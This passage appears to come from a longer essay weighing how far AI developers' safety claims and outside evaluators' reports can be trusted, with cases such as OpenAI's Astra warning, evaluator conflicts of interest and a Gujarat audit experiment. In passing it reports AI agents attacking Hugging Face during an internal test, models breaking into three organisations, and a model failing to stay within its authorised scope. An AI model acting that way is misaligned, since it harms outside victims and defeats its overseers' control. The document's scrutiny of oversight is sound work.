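OpenAI first warned about Astra on 7 August in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), writing that it "cannot rule out" that the model had reached the Critical level. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. According to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), this may have been the first time a leading developer publicly slowed down a model because of cyber concerns. OpenAI had to isolate the model more strictly, encrypt saved copies and monitor everything it did, including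 its written reasoning. The model also had to pass a behaviour test before staff could use it.

The precautions also made the model less useful to customers. Only a small group of trusted testers got the strongest hacking tools. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI warned the safeguards might mistake legitimate activity, even work unrelated to cybersecurity, for misuse and interrupt it. If that happened in software a business had built on the model, the task would stop. A customer who pays for an agent to work overnight has reason to prefer a competitor whose model doesn't interrupt legitimate work.

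A public warning also exposes the developer to legal risk. If someone used Astra in a serious attack and the victims sued, OpenAI's statement would help them prove that the company knew what the model could do. The statement could also help the defence by showing that the company had warned people and taken precautions, but lawyers would usually prefer that a client not describe its product this way.

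These costs were real but limited. Astra's release began 27 days after the first warning, and OpenAI had said from the start that it would eventually release the model. OpenAI also paused much of its model development for two weeks, but the journalist Deepa Seetharaman attributes that pause to the attack on Hugging Face, which did not involve Astra. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites both the attack and the early findings about Astra as reasons for strengthening the company's safeguards, so outsiders cannot determine exactly how much of the cost came from each.

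### What an alarm can earn

The charge of advertising is plausible because the definition of the Critical level reads much like a product description. Banks and software companies want to find unknown flaws in their systems before criminals do, and OpenAI was telling them that Astra could do this largely unaided. Seetharaman reports that OpenAI officials also said on the day of the announcement that Astra was significantly more capable than the company's best public model. A MacRumors (2026) article on the hacking concerns mentions that Astra had solved ten open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science for around $2,000.

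OpenAI publicized its August warning by giving it first to Axios, which published it as *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), marked "Exclusive". Two days after confirming the danger, the company launched the model with the slogan quoted in Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Such a quick move to celebration suggests that OpenAI was not only admitting to a hazard.

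Restricting access may even increase demand. Anthropic limits its Mythos model to selected companies because the model can exploit the software flaws it finds. Apple, one of those companies, has recently received so many reports of bugs in its software that it limited submissions to its reward scheme. A company in Apple's position has good reason to want early access, and the ability that makes the model dangerous is part of its appeal.

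A warning that also serves as advertising can still be true. Irregular and AISI both found that Astra was far better at hacking than OpenAI's earlier models, so the critics' strongest charge is that OpenAI profited from an accurate warning. In that case, the warning is reliable because outsiders confirmed it, but it is weak evidence that OpenAI would admit to something that could only hurt sales.

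Critics also suspect that developers raise alarms to get rules that favour them. If lawmakers are frightened into requiring extensive testing, a company that already has hundreds of testers can comply easily, while a small rival may have to give up. Anthropic's announcement gives this suspicion some support. The company wrote that encouraging laws that make developers publish safety frameworks was "exactly what our RSP had set out to do". It had written the first such framework, so the laws require it to do something it was already doing.

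Yet a company that sincerely wanted safer AI would also hope that governments copied its methods, so its success fits both explanations. The details of its proposals are more informative. Anthropic's policy recommends trying to spare smaller developers unnecessary compliance costs, which a company trying to shut them out would have no reason to suggest. And Williams and Freund criticise Anthropic for not pressing hard enough for strong regulation. If it were raising alarms mainly to get laws that hold back its rivals, we would expect it to press harder. The charge would be much stronger against a company that lobbied for expensive rules and for an exemption from them.

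### A dangerous ability and a lack of control

A company's warning about its model can make the product look better or worse, depending largely on the danger it describes. A company that says its model can break into almost anything is describing an ability that some customers will pay for. But if it says the model does things it was told not to do, it is admitting a fault, and businesses would avoid such a model for the same reason they wouldn't hire an excellent accountant who sometimes moved money without permission.

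By this test, OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra ran against its interest much more clearly than the Critical label did. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI gave up the income from a nearly ready product, for a reason that reflected badly on its main line of models. The story appeared only weeks after the company had praised GPT-6 Astra for staying within its scope.

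OpenAI's decision to shelve the model is stronger evidence of concern than a written warning, because a company that didn't believe its own test results would have had little reason to forgo the sales. But the model may also have disappointed OpenAI in other ways, and citing safety is less embarrassing than admitting poor performance. OpenAI was also under close public scrutiny after the Hugging Face attack and had strong reason to avoid another incident. And the loss turned out to be temporary, since the company launched GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Even so, the shelving is the best evidence from 2026 that an adverse test result can stop a release at OpenAI.

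The Critical label shows that OpenAI will announce an alarming result when it can still sell the model with restrictions. The shelving is more relevant to anyone who doubts that OpenAI would delay a profitable model, because it shows that the company will sometimes choose not to sell.

### Who spoke first

A reader can learn about a company's candour both from bad news itself and from the way it came out. Suppose candid companies report 80% of the incidents that no outsider knows about, and evasive companies report 10%. A reader who thinks a company is equally likely to be candid or evasive, and then sees it report such an incident, should be about 89% confident that it is candid.

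Now suppose a newspaper uncovers the incident and asks the company about it. Suppose also that candid companies confirm such stories 95% of the time and evasive ones 80%, because a false denial is risky. The confirmation alone should raise the reader's confidence that the company is candid only from 50% to 54%. But if the company had known about the incident for some time, its earlier silence is also evidence. If only 20% of candid companies would have kept quiet, compared with 90% of evasive ones, her confidence should fall to about 21%. These percentages are invented, but the ordering holds as long as candid companies volunteer more than evasive ones do.

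The clearest voluntary admission came in October 2024, when Anthropic listed several ways it had fallen short of its own policy. It had finished one round of tests three days late, and some of its tests had lacked basic methods for drawing out a model's abilities, such as letting it make several attempts. Outsiders could hardly have discovered the second fault. Anthropic judged that all the shortfalls posed minimal risk, and a company may admit to small faults to seem honest about large ones. But Anthropic also gave critics a specific reason to question its results.

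The incidents of 2026 were more serious, and most were disclosed less voluntarily. Hugging Face made the July attack public on 16 July. OpenAI found four days later that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to the technical report it published in August. By then other people were already looking for the culprit, so OpenAI's admission is weaker evidence of its candour than its August warning about Astra. It published that warning the day after reaching its conclusion, before any outsider could have known.

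On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests, some as far back as April, according to Anadolu Agency. To its credit, no press report had forced the disclosure. But the Hugging Face attack had already led people to ask whether other developers' tests had gone wrong in the same way, and the three organisations might have traced the break-ins themselves. The disclosure is good evidence of candour, though weaker than it would have been in June. How much the delay since April counts against Anthropic depends on when it noticed the break-ins. If it found them only in July, the delay suggests poor monitoring rather than concealment.

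Google confirmed an incident only after a press report, much as in the newspaper case above. The confirmation makes the facts more certain but is almost no evidence that Google would have reported them unprompted. OpenAI was also slow to tell the Australian government about an incident involving a Medicare portal. A company may need time to establish what its agents did, and an early account may be wrong. But telling those affected late is worse than telling the public late, because those affected may need to close a security hole or check their records. A short private warning would have let them do so without committing OpenAI to a full account.

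## Do outside evaluators escape the problem?

An outside evaluator earns nothing from customers when a developer releases a model, so the most obvious reason to distrust a system card doesn't apply to a report by METR, or by SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology. But the evaluator has interests of its own, because the developer decides whether to give it access, what to show it and whether to invite it back.

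### The case for an outside audit

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed frontier AI auditing, in which an auditor with secure access to a developer's confidential information would verify its safety and security claims and compare its practices with accepted standards. They argue that publishing more would not be enough, because developers have legitimate reasons to keep many details secret and interpreting those details takes expertise. Listed companies already have their accounts audited this way. They do not publish every invoice, but an accountant with access to the invoices gives an opinion on the totals.

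The audit would cover the whole company as well as its models. A model can do harm before it goes on sale, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face during an internal test. A thief could also steal a model that the developer considered too dangerous to release. An auditor who examined only released products might miss both dangers.

Some auditors will see much more than others, so the paper defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that indicate how much confidence an audit deserves.

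| Level | What the auditor can do | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Assess mainly a particular system, relying heavily on information from the company | The best current practice, recommended as a baseline |
| AAL-2 | See more confidential information, rely less on the company's statements, and assess risks across the company | Recommended soon for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | Take still less for granted, across all the relevant systems and processes | Not yet feasible |
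| AAL-4 | Rule out any significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

Auditors need deeper access at higher levels. This access might include the model's internal workings, training processes, records of how the company allocates computing power, minutes of safety decisions and interviews with staff.

An auditor's independence removes one source of error, but it can't make up for evidence the auditor never saw. At AAL-1, even an honest auditor may be repeating figures that the company supplied. METR, for example, agreed with OpenAI's verdict on GPT-5.6 Sol partly because of OpenAI's own benchmark scores.

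Miles Brundage and his co-authors do not assume that outside auditors are independent. They want auditors to disclose their financial relationships, and they want standard contract terms so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor. People who move between a developer and an auditor would have to observe a cooling-off period. They also call for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

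### What an evaluator has to lose

METR does not accept fees from AI companies. But NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that METR has disclosed a reason to keep up "a cordial relationship with AI companies", because it works with unreleased models and uses products without paying for all the computing. For an organisation that studies unreleased models, losing access could matter more than losing a fee. A developer that disliked a report could invite a different evaluator next time, without cancelling a contract or explaining itself.

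Developers also control how long evaluators have to test a model. NPR reports that SecureBio and OpenAI agreed on five business days for testing GPT-6 Astra before its release, but SecureBio got four. It reduced the scope of its work. The standard SecureBio follows suggests that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. An evaluator in a hurry will probably find fewer dangerous abilities, so a short deadline can favour the developer even if the evaluator is impartial. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the nonprofit AI Futures Project, said that the companies "have all the bargaining power".

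Some evaluators have business ties to the developers they evaluate. In mid-September, Anthropic announced that staff from the consulting firm Accenture would work inside Anthropic as evaluators, with access like that of employees. Accenture already had a separate arrangement with Anthropic to encourage businesses to adopt Anthropic's AI tools. Accenture could therefore lose business if its evaluators found a serious problem, yet neither company mentioned this in its press release.

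Goodfire, a company that analyses the inner workings of models, has ties to two developers. Anthropic invested in it in April 2025, and OpenAI chose it as an embedded assessor in November 2026. Between those dates, OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and Goodfire declined, according to a press report cited in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. If Anthropic still holds its shares, it gains when Goodfire pleases customers such as OpenAI, but it might also gain from a report that embarrassed OpenAI. Readers can therefore see that Goodfire has a conflict of interest, but they can't tell whether it would bias Goodfire for or against OpenAI.

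Other ties are personal. METR has disclosed that it shares a research centre with some AI company staff, and that some people on one of its projects had close personal relationships with company employees. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. A METR spokesperson replied that Christiano had joined after the investigation ended. The field has a few dozen organisations worldwide, and Robin Bloomfield, who worked in nuclear safety before turning to AI, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have crossed paths in their careers.

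Research on auditors suggests how working closely with a developer might affect an evaluator's verdict. In *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (2006), Don Moore, Philip Tetlock, Lloyd Tanlu and Max Bazerman argued that auditors come to see the accounts as the client does, gradually and mostly without noticing, and rarely decide to sell their opinions. They called this gradual change moral seduction. For instance, an auditor who lets a doubtful figure pass one year will find it awkward to object the next, because he would have to admit he had been too lenient. Their argument rests mainly on psychological research, and they did not measure how often real audits go wrong. If they are right, though, an evaluator who has worked with the same safety team for three years may need more checking than one who arrived last month, even though she understands the model better.

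### Donors and beliefs

Most of the prominent evaluators are nonprofits that depend on outside funding. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) traced the connections between AI companies, charities and the twelve members of the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of outside evaluators. He found that billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund charities, which in turn fund evaluators, and that staff move freely between the companies, charities and evaluators. Many of the charities belong to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has spent heavily on reducing the risks of AI. He asks how people would feel if the companies were BP and Shell, and whether passing the money through a charity removes its influence.

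A financial interest probably influences an evaluator less when it belongs to a donor. A donor with shares in Anthropic would profit if an evaluator went easy on the company, but the evaluator may know little about the donor's holdings, and the donor may never learn of a particular test. A developer that can refuse the evaluator access next month has more direct influence. Still, an evaluator with one large donor has reason to consider what that donor wants.

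The charge about effective altruism is also harder to use than it looks, because a donor's shares in a developer would favour reassuring verdicts, while a conviction that AI may destroy humanity would favour alarming ones. Curi reports that critics have singled out some evaluators for having both kinds of tie. A critic who blames the shares when METR reassures people and the conviction when it alarms them is poisoning the well.

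### The Forum's standard, clause by clause

In December 2025, the AI Evaluator Forum published its rules on independence as AEF-1, a standard of about 19 pages with a checklist that evaluators fill in and publish with their results. Transluce, a nonprofit research group that evaluates models, founded and chairs the Forum, according to the group's *Governance* page. People involved with the Forum pointed Joe Bak-Coleman to AEF-1 after his first post. In a second post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), he argued that the standard was full of loopholes.

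| Clause | What it requires | Bak-Coleman's objection |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | The developer does not control the evaluator, through its organisation or its finances | A rival developer could control the evaluator |
| 2.4 | The evaluator clearly discloses relevant potential conflicts of interest | The questions are too lenient about family, friends and colleagues |
| 2.4(3) | The evaluator discloses equity stakes, including a competitor's stake in it | Disclosure does not prevent the arrangement |
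| 2.4(5) | The evaluator states whether its staff on the project also work for the developer or a direct competitor | The question misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers |

He also objects that donors may hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies, and that no clause can stop a developer from using future access to pressure evaluators.

The objection to clause 2.4(5) is the strongest, because other fields fixed this problem long ago. The scientific journal PNAS counts any competing interest from the 48 months before an author submits a paper. Bak-Coleman gives three examples of what AEF-1 missed. One evaluator was discussing a job with Anthropic while working on METR's assessment of the company, and the checklist correctly recorded that nobody was employed by both. A former OpenAI employee worked on a METR report that evaluated OpenAI, and the checklist did not mention his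 old job. A researcher who had consulted for OpenAI and contributed to the GPT-4o system card later co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated GPT-4o.

When American heart specialists write treatment guidelines, a panel member with ties to a company whose product competes with the one under review may join the discussion but may not vote. An organization that evaluates AI models could treat ties to rival developers the same way. For example, a researcher with shares in Anthropic could help design a test of an OpenAI model but leave the verdict to others.

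To show how much the checklist could miss, Bak-Coleman imagines a brother and sister who start an AI company with their father's money. The brother gives his sister his shares and leaves to found an evaluation organisation, which their father's charity funds. While he is evaluating the company, she offers him a job at four times his salary. He could answer every specific question in the checklist without revealing any of this. Keeping quiet would clearly breach the general duty in clause 2.4 to disclose relevant conflicts, but that duty is weakened by leaving each evaluator to decide what is relevant.

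The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter of 18 September, is stricter than clause 2.2. Its signatories want no frontier AI company, rival or otherwise, to own or govern an embedded evaluator. They would also rule out other significant business with such companies and any payment that depends on the findings. Accenture's work for Anthropic would seem to break the rule on other business, unless that work doesn't count as significant. On future access, the signatories ask for protection from retaliation and for funding that continues after an unflattering report. The letter doesn't cover pending job offers.

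### What the ties prove

Bak-Coleman accuses outside evaluators of bias and inconsistent commitments, the same two objections that critics raise against developers. He bases the charge of bias on who funds the evaluators. For the charge of inconsistency, he quotes METR's own policy, under which staff should ask whether a reasonable outsider would trust an assessment materially less if METR published every potential conflict in full, and he suggests that the evaluators fail this test.

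The charge of inconsistency only partly succeeds, because METR has publicly described many of its own ties. Bak-Coleman cites the disclosures section of METR's report for the job talks with Anthropic, so METR apparently told readers about them even though AEF-1 has no question about them. Someone who read only the "No" in the checklist would still have been misled, and METR could fix that by adding a question.

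He has shown that evaluators have reasons to be biased, but he doesn't compare the verdicts of those with ties and those without. Lundh's team made that comparison for drug trials, and without such a comparison nobody can say how much the ties affect the results. METR's assessment of Anthropic shows how hard it is to guess. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, and thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes a METR researcher who thought that Anthropic had already crossed a danger threshold in its own policy. These findings don't look biased in Anthropic's favour, but METR published the report two weeks before Anthropic listed its shares, and investors may well have liked the news that its models were improving so fast.

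Bak-Coleman may be biased too. He went looking for ties and mostly reports the ones he found. He dismisses predictions that AI will destroy humanity as "crank claims", so he probably began with little sympathy for groups that take them seriously. None of this affects whether Anthropic invested in Goodfire. He also acknowledges that nothing published shows Anthropic controlling Goodfire, and that some Forum members, such as the Center for Democracy and Technology, don't fit the pattern. His evidence is good enough to help readers decide what to check, such as any judgement in METR's report that a job applicant might have wanted to soften.

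Evaluators that disclose their conflicts of interest do not deserve less trust than competitors that disclose nothing. *Audit Cards* (2025), a proposal for standard disclosures, examined existing evaluation reports and found that most omitted the auditors' backgrounds, conflicts of interest and kind of access. METR and SecureBio look worse than evaluators that omit this information partly because they have disclosed it.

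### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence that an auditor's incentives matter comes from a two-year experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan describe it in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Polluting plants in the state had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its auditor, so an auditor who reported a violation could expect to lose a client.

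The researchers divided the plants at random into two groups. One kept the old system. For the other, they changed the auditors' incentives in several ways:

- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random, so a plant could not pick a lenient one or reward him with more work.
- They paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund.
- They sent other technicians to a random sample of plants to repeat the measurements, a procedure known as back-checking.
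- In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate reports.

The plants were assigned to the two groups at random, so the groups should have been similar at the start, and later differences were probably due to the new rules. Under the old system, auditors typically reported emissions just below the legal limit, although actual emissions were often above it. Under the new one, they reported much more truthfully and passed far fewer plants that exceeded the limit. The plants then reduced their emissions, presumably because they could no longer count on a clean report.

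Each change removes a different temptation. Suppose a false reading would earn an auditor 10,000 rupees in future business, and technicians recheck one plant in five. Cheating loses him money on average if getting caught costs him more than 50,000 rupees. Random assignment removes most of the 10,000 rupees, because the plant can't hire him again. An auditor with no reason to please the plant might still invent a reading to save himself trouble, but back-checks deter that. The researchers introduced most of these changes together, so the experiment can't show precisely how much each contributed.

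AI evaluations differ from Gujarat's smokestack audits in several ways. A second technician can check a smokestack reading by measuring the same gas, but an opinion about whether safeguards will hold can't be checked by repeating a measurement. Gujarat also had a regulator that received the reports and could punish plants. Random assignment requires interchangeable auditors, and only a handful of groups may be competent to test a model's knowledge of biological weapons. Back-checking should be easier for AI in one respect, because a developer can save an exact copy of a model and let a second team rerun the tests months later.

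### Who selects, who pays and who may publish

By late 2026, developers had agreed to more outside testing than ever, but on terms quite unlike those in Gujarat.

| Arrangement | Who selects the evaluator | Who pays | Who may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat experiment | Chance | A central fund, at a fixed rate | The auditor reports to the regulator |
| METR's assessment of Anthropic | Anthropic invited METR | METR's donors, though Anthropic provides access and use of its models | METR, after Anthropic's redactions |
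| OpenAI's embedded assessments | OpenAI | METR takes no fee, and OpenAI supplies tools and computing | The assessors, within agreed limits |
| White House accord | Each company | Left open | Left open |

Six companies signed the voluntary accord on 29 September, each promising to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported in October that nobody had settled how to fund these evaluators, how much access they would get or who they would report to. A company could therefore keep its promise by hiring a friendly firm for a narrow review. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could "do more to protect AI companies than people".

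Letting the company choose which reports to publish can weaken a verdict even if every evaluator is honest, so an evaluator's right to publish whatever it finds matters as much as its honesty. Suppose the company hires five evaluators whose mistakes are unrelated, each as accurate as the disinterested tester who passed 10% of unsafe models and whose "safe" verdict raised a reader's confidence from 80% to 97%. An unsafe model will get at least one favourable report about 41% of the time. If the company publishes a single favourable report, the reader's confidence should therefore rise only to about 91%, which is hardly better than the 89% she reached with the interested tester.

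METR had a limited right to publish its findings about Anthropic. According to METR's explanation, reprinted in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, Anthropic could remove any non-public information, but METR could publish its overall conclusions about the risk, reveal that Anthropic had made redactions and state whether its findings depended on them. Anthropic removed much of the evidence that METR considered most informative, so the public had to rely on METR's judgement more than METR thought ideal. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, who conceded "We redacted a lot" and said the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. This may be true, but METR's own interests matter more because readers have to take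 its word where they might have had an argument that specialists could check.

OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Apollo, which tests whether models deceive their developers, is sending six people for four months and will publish two reports. According to the terms quoted by thezvi, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it some other way. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal, which is valuable because it shows readers some of the places where information is missing.

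Other terms are narrower. METR wanted to survey misbehaviour broadly and examine incidents inside the company, but its first assessment covers one large training run. Transluce has six weeks and cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Goodfire's findings are primarily for OpenAI's own researchers. On thezvi's reading, none of the four will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* had described such work as open-ended testing in which outside teams apply their own methods. An evaluator that chooses its own methods can still miss a problem outside the agreed scope.

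In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match Anthropic's pledge to embed evaluators with employee-level access. Three former OpenAI safety researchers regard the November terms as a retreat from that promise. They may hold a grudge, because OpenAI dismissed them for breaking its rules on sensitive information, but readers can compare the promise with the terms. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI's announcement offers "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", which is less than an employee gets.

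The dismissals might also affect what evaluators learn. Two of the three researchers believe they lost their jobs over how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. One of them wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak to third parties. Outsiders can't tell from the public statements who is right. But evaluators depend on employees to tell them which records are worth reading, and frightened employees will tell them less, whatever OpenAI intended.

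Under the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate a model itself, so the developer doesn't choose the tester. According to the Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group that supports the change, draft rules would give the Commission access to a model's weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned), the computers that run it, and everything the developer's own employees can see. For routine testing, the EU relies more on a voluntary code of practice, which calls for outside evaluators to have "appropriate" access but doesn't define it closely. A government can have interests too, such as protecting a national industry, but the developer can't replace it with another evaluator.

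A central fund would bring AI testing closer to the Gujarat system. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that the leading developers pay into one, with the Frontier Model Forum, their industry association, providing the first money. Evaluators would no longer depend on a fee from the company they were testing. But if each developer could still choose its evaluator, it could reward lenient ones with more work. And if the association controlled the fund, developers could agree to cut off an evaluator that troubled them all. Someone other than the developers and their association would have to assign the evaluators and send a second team to recheck some of their results.

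## Which discounts should a reader apply to a safety report?

Readers will depend mostly on what developers publish until someone else assigns evaluators and rechecks their work. A system card contains many different claims, and a reader who discounts them all equally will trust some too little and others too much.

### Six kinds of claim

A claim deserves a larger discount when the company had more freedom in reaching it and when outsiders are less likely to catch a mistake. The table applies both criteria to the two objections.

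| Kind of claim | Objection that applies | Discount | What would remove the discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| A result that others can reproduce | Critical balance, but only for the choice of test | Small | A successful rerun, and a list of the other tests the company ran |
| A result that others cannot reproduce | Critical balance, for the choice of test, set-up and scoring | Moderate | A rerun by a second team on the same copy of the model, with settings fixed in advance |
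| A judgement that the model has not crossed a threshold | Critical balance | Large | A decision rule written before the results, and an outside evaluator who saw the evidence and reached the same view |
| An omission | Critical balance | From none to large, depending on how likely it is that the company ran the test | A list of planned tests, published before the results |
| An adverse finding | Usually neither | None, or small if the finding also advertises the model | Outside confirmation |
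| A promise | Conflicting commitments | Small while the promise is cheap to keep, large once it is expensive | A record of keeping costly promises, or an outside body that can enforce this one |

Nobody has measured these discounts, so their sizes are reasoned judgements, and their order matters more than the labels. Drug trials offer some support for the order. Lundh's team found more fault with sponsors' conclusions than with their methods, so a company's verdict probably deserves a larger discount than the scores behind it. Someone who thinks testers' professional pride influences them more than their shares do might still call the second discount small.

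A reader can't discount an omission, because it makes no claim. If a company writes nothing about persuasion, she learns nothing about persuasion. But if the company publishes one biology test and she has reason to think it ran four, she should trust its verdict on biological weapons less. A promise differs from the other rows because it concerns the company's future conduct. Discounting it changes what she expects the company to do after a bad result, but not her view of the present model.

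### A similar proposal from research ethics

David Resnik and Kevin Elliott, who study the ethics of science, made a comparable proposal in *Taking Financial Relationships into Account When Assessing Research* (2013). Critics of disclosure rules had argued that readers should judge a study only on its scientific merits. Resnik and Elliott agreed that merits matter, but replied that readers often can't detect the influence of money by examining the study. They suggested asking five questions:

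- Do the sponsor, the institution or the researchers have a significant financial stake in the outcome?
- Do their financial interests coincide with the goal of objective and reliable research?
- Do they have a history of biasing research for financial reasons?
- How easily could someone manipulate this research to serve those interests?
- Does any oversight exist that would reduce bias?

They thought a financial relationship could undermine a study's credibility, make no difference to it, or even enhance it, depending on the answers. For example, a manufacturer that must replace every faulty battery has a good financial reason to want an accurate safety test.

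The table is based on Resnik and Elliott's view that having an interest should not carry a flat penalty. Their question about manipulation is also the main reason for dividing a system card into claims, since a company can slant an opinion far more easily than a published score. They assess a study as a whole, but a single rating for a 200-page card would hide that difference. They also consider only money, so their questions don't cover a company that breaks a promise for some other reason.

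The table has no row for their question about history, and a reader would do well to add one. When outsiders have contradicted one of a company's reassuring claims, as AISI did with OpenAI's statement that GPT-6 Astra was better at staying within its authorised scope, a reader has reason to discount the company's next claim of that kind more heavily.

### Weapons and misalignment in the Claude Opus 5.5 card

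In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released with the model on 22 September, Anthropic treats the model as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities for chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated three weeks earlier, explains the difference. A CB-1 model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, while a CB-2 model could do the work of the rare experts needed to develop a new one.

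The CB-1 judgement is an adverse finding, so a reader can accept it with almost no discount. Anthropic released the model with expanded biological safeguards, which cost money to run and may turn away some legitimate biologists.

The judgement that Opus 5.5 falls short of CB-2 deserves a large discount. Anthropic reasons that the model performed much like Mythos 5.1 and still had several weaknesses that kept Mythos 5.1 below the threshold. The new judgement therefore depends on the old one, which Anthropic said it held "with some uncertainty". The summary for Opus 5.5 doesn't repeat those words. Comparing each model only with the previous one can also hide a gradual rise. If five successive models each gained 3 points on a 100-point test, every comparison would show a modest gain, but the total would be 15 points.

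The threshold has changed too. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, thezvi objects that Anthropic used to ask whether a model would significantly help people trying to make such weapons, and now asks only whether it could substitute for scarce experts. A model that let an existing expert work twice as fast might have crossed the old threshold but not the new one. He adds that Anthropic's policy calls the change a revision, but the Opus 4.8 system card calls it a clarification. Careless drafting could explain the two labels, so they are poor evidence of insincerity. The change itself better supports the critical-balance argument, because it made an unwelcome verdict less likely.

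In the summary, Anthropic cites no outside testing for this judgement. If independent biologists ran their own tests and also placed the model below CB-2, most of the discount would no longer apply, but the part that comes from the choice of threshold would remain.

Anthropic rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, in which a model acts on aims its makers did not intend, as low. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July, repeats a rating of "very low" for the company's Fable 5 model. Six days later, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations, and by 1 September it had raised the rating to "low" because of such incidents. The increase needs little discount because it counts against the company, although the old rating would have been hard to defend once the incidents were public. The claim that the risk is no worse than low is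 still a judgement in the company's favour.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) supports the rating with eight main claims. One is that a model is very unlikely to have severe misalignment that affects its behaviour everywhere without the company noticing. Another is that if a model did, the company's other precautions would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.

When a verdict depends on several claims like these, the discounts multiply, so modest doubts about each claim can produce a large doubt about the verdict. In an invented example, a company estimates a 5% chance of hidden misalignment and a 40% chance that its precautions would then fail, which makes the combined risk 2%. A reader who thinks both estimates are somewhat optimistic, and prefers 10% and 50%, would put the risk at 5%, two and a half times as high.

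Anthropic lists several ways its argument could fail. For instance, models may recognise tests more often than it believes, and their abilities may change suddenly as they grow. By van Laar's standard, listing these possibilities is better than treating the question as closed. The list gives readers a reason to trust Anthropic's description of its reasoning, but it doesn't remove those risks.

An outside check of this reasoning, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), appeared four weeks after the release. The reviewers worked for METR, used only Anthropic's internal version of the report, and called their review "relatively lightweight". Reviewers who see only a company's own report can find weak steps in its argument but not incidents the company left out. Anthropic had the right to veto the review, though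 it removed nothing and METR changed none of its conclusions. A veto right still makes a published review weaker evidence, because readers would probably never hear of a review that the company blocked.

Developers can give reviewers more access. METR (2026) received an unredacted copy of an earlier report, on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage work inside the company, along with other material. A reviewer who has read the redacted passages can at least tell readers whether they matter.

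### How fast Claude speeds up AI research

Anthropic's third judgement is about how much AI speeds up AI research. If models greatly speed up building their successors, new dangers could appear faster than anyone can test for them. Anthropic wrote in the Opus 5.5 card that its internal measures "do not show a sustained AI-attributable 2× acceleration" in its progress, and that external testing had produced consistent findings.

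The outside test was narrow. METR (2026) had ten business days of access and used five tasks, one of them based on a contest to train a small language model quickly. It called the evaluation preliminary, and did not try to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies or assess whether the model was aligned. METR took no payment, but Anthropic could edit the summary before METR approved it. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), names METR among the outside evaluators in the same paragraph as the model's record score on an alignment test, so a customer could easily assume that METR had checked the model's alignment.

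"Consistent with" is also a weak phrase. If METR would probably have got similar results whether research was running at 1.5 or 2.5 times the old speed, its results do little to show which is true.

Six weeks later, METR published a much deeper study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), after eleven weeks of work with Anthropic's internal data and staff. This is the assessment from which Anthropic redacted most of the best evidence. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports the main estimate, that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had been rising since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

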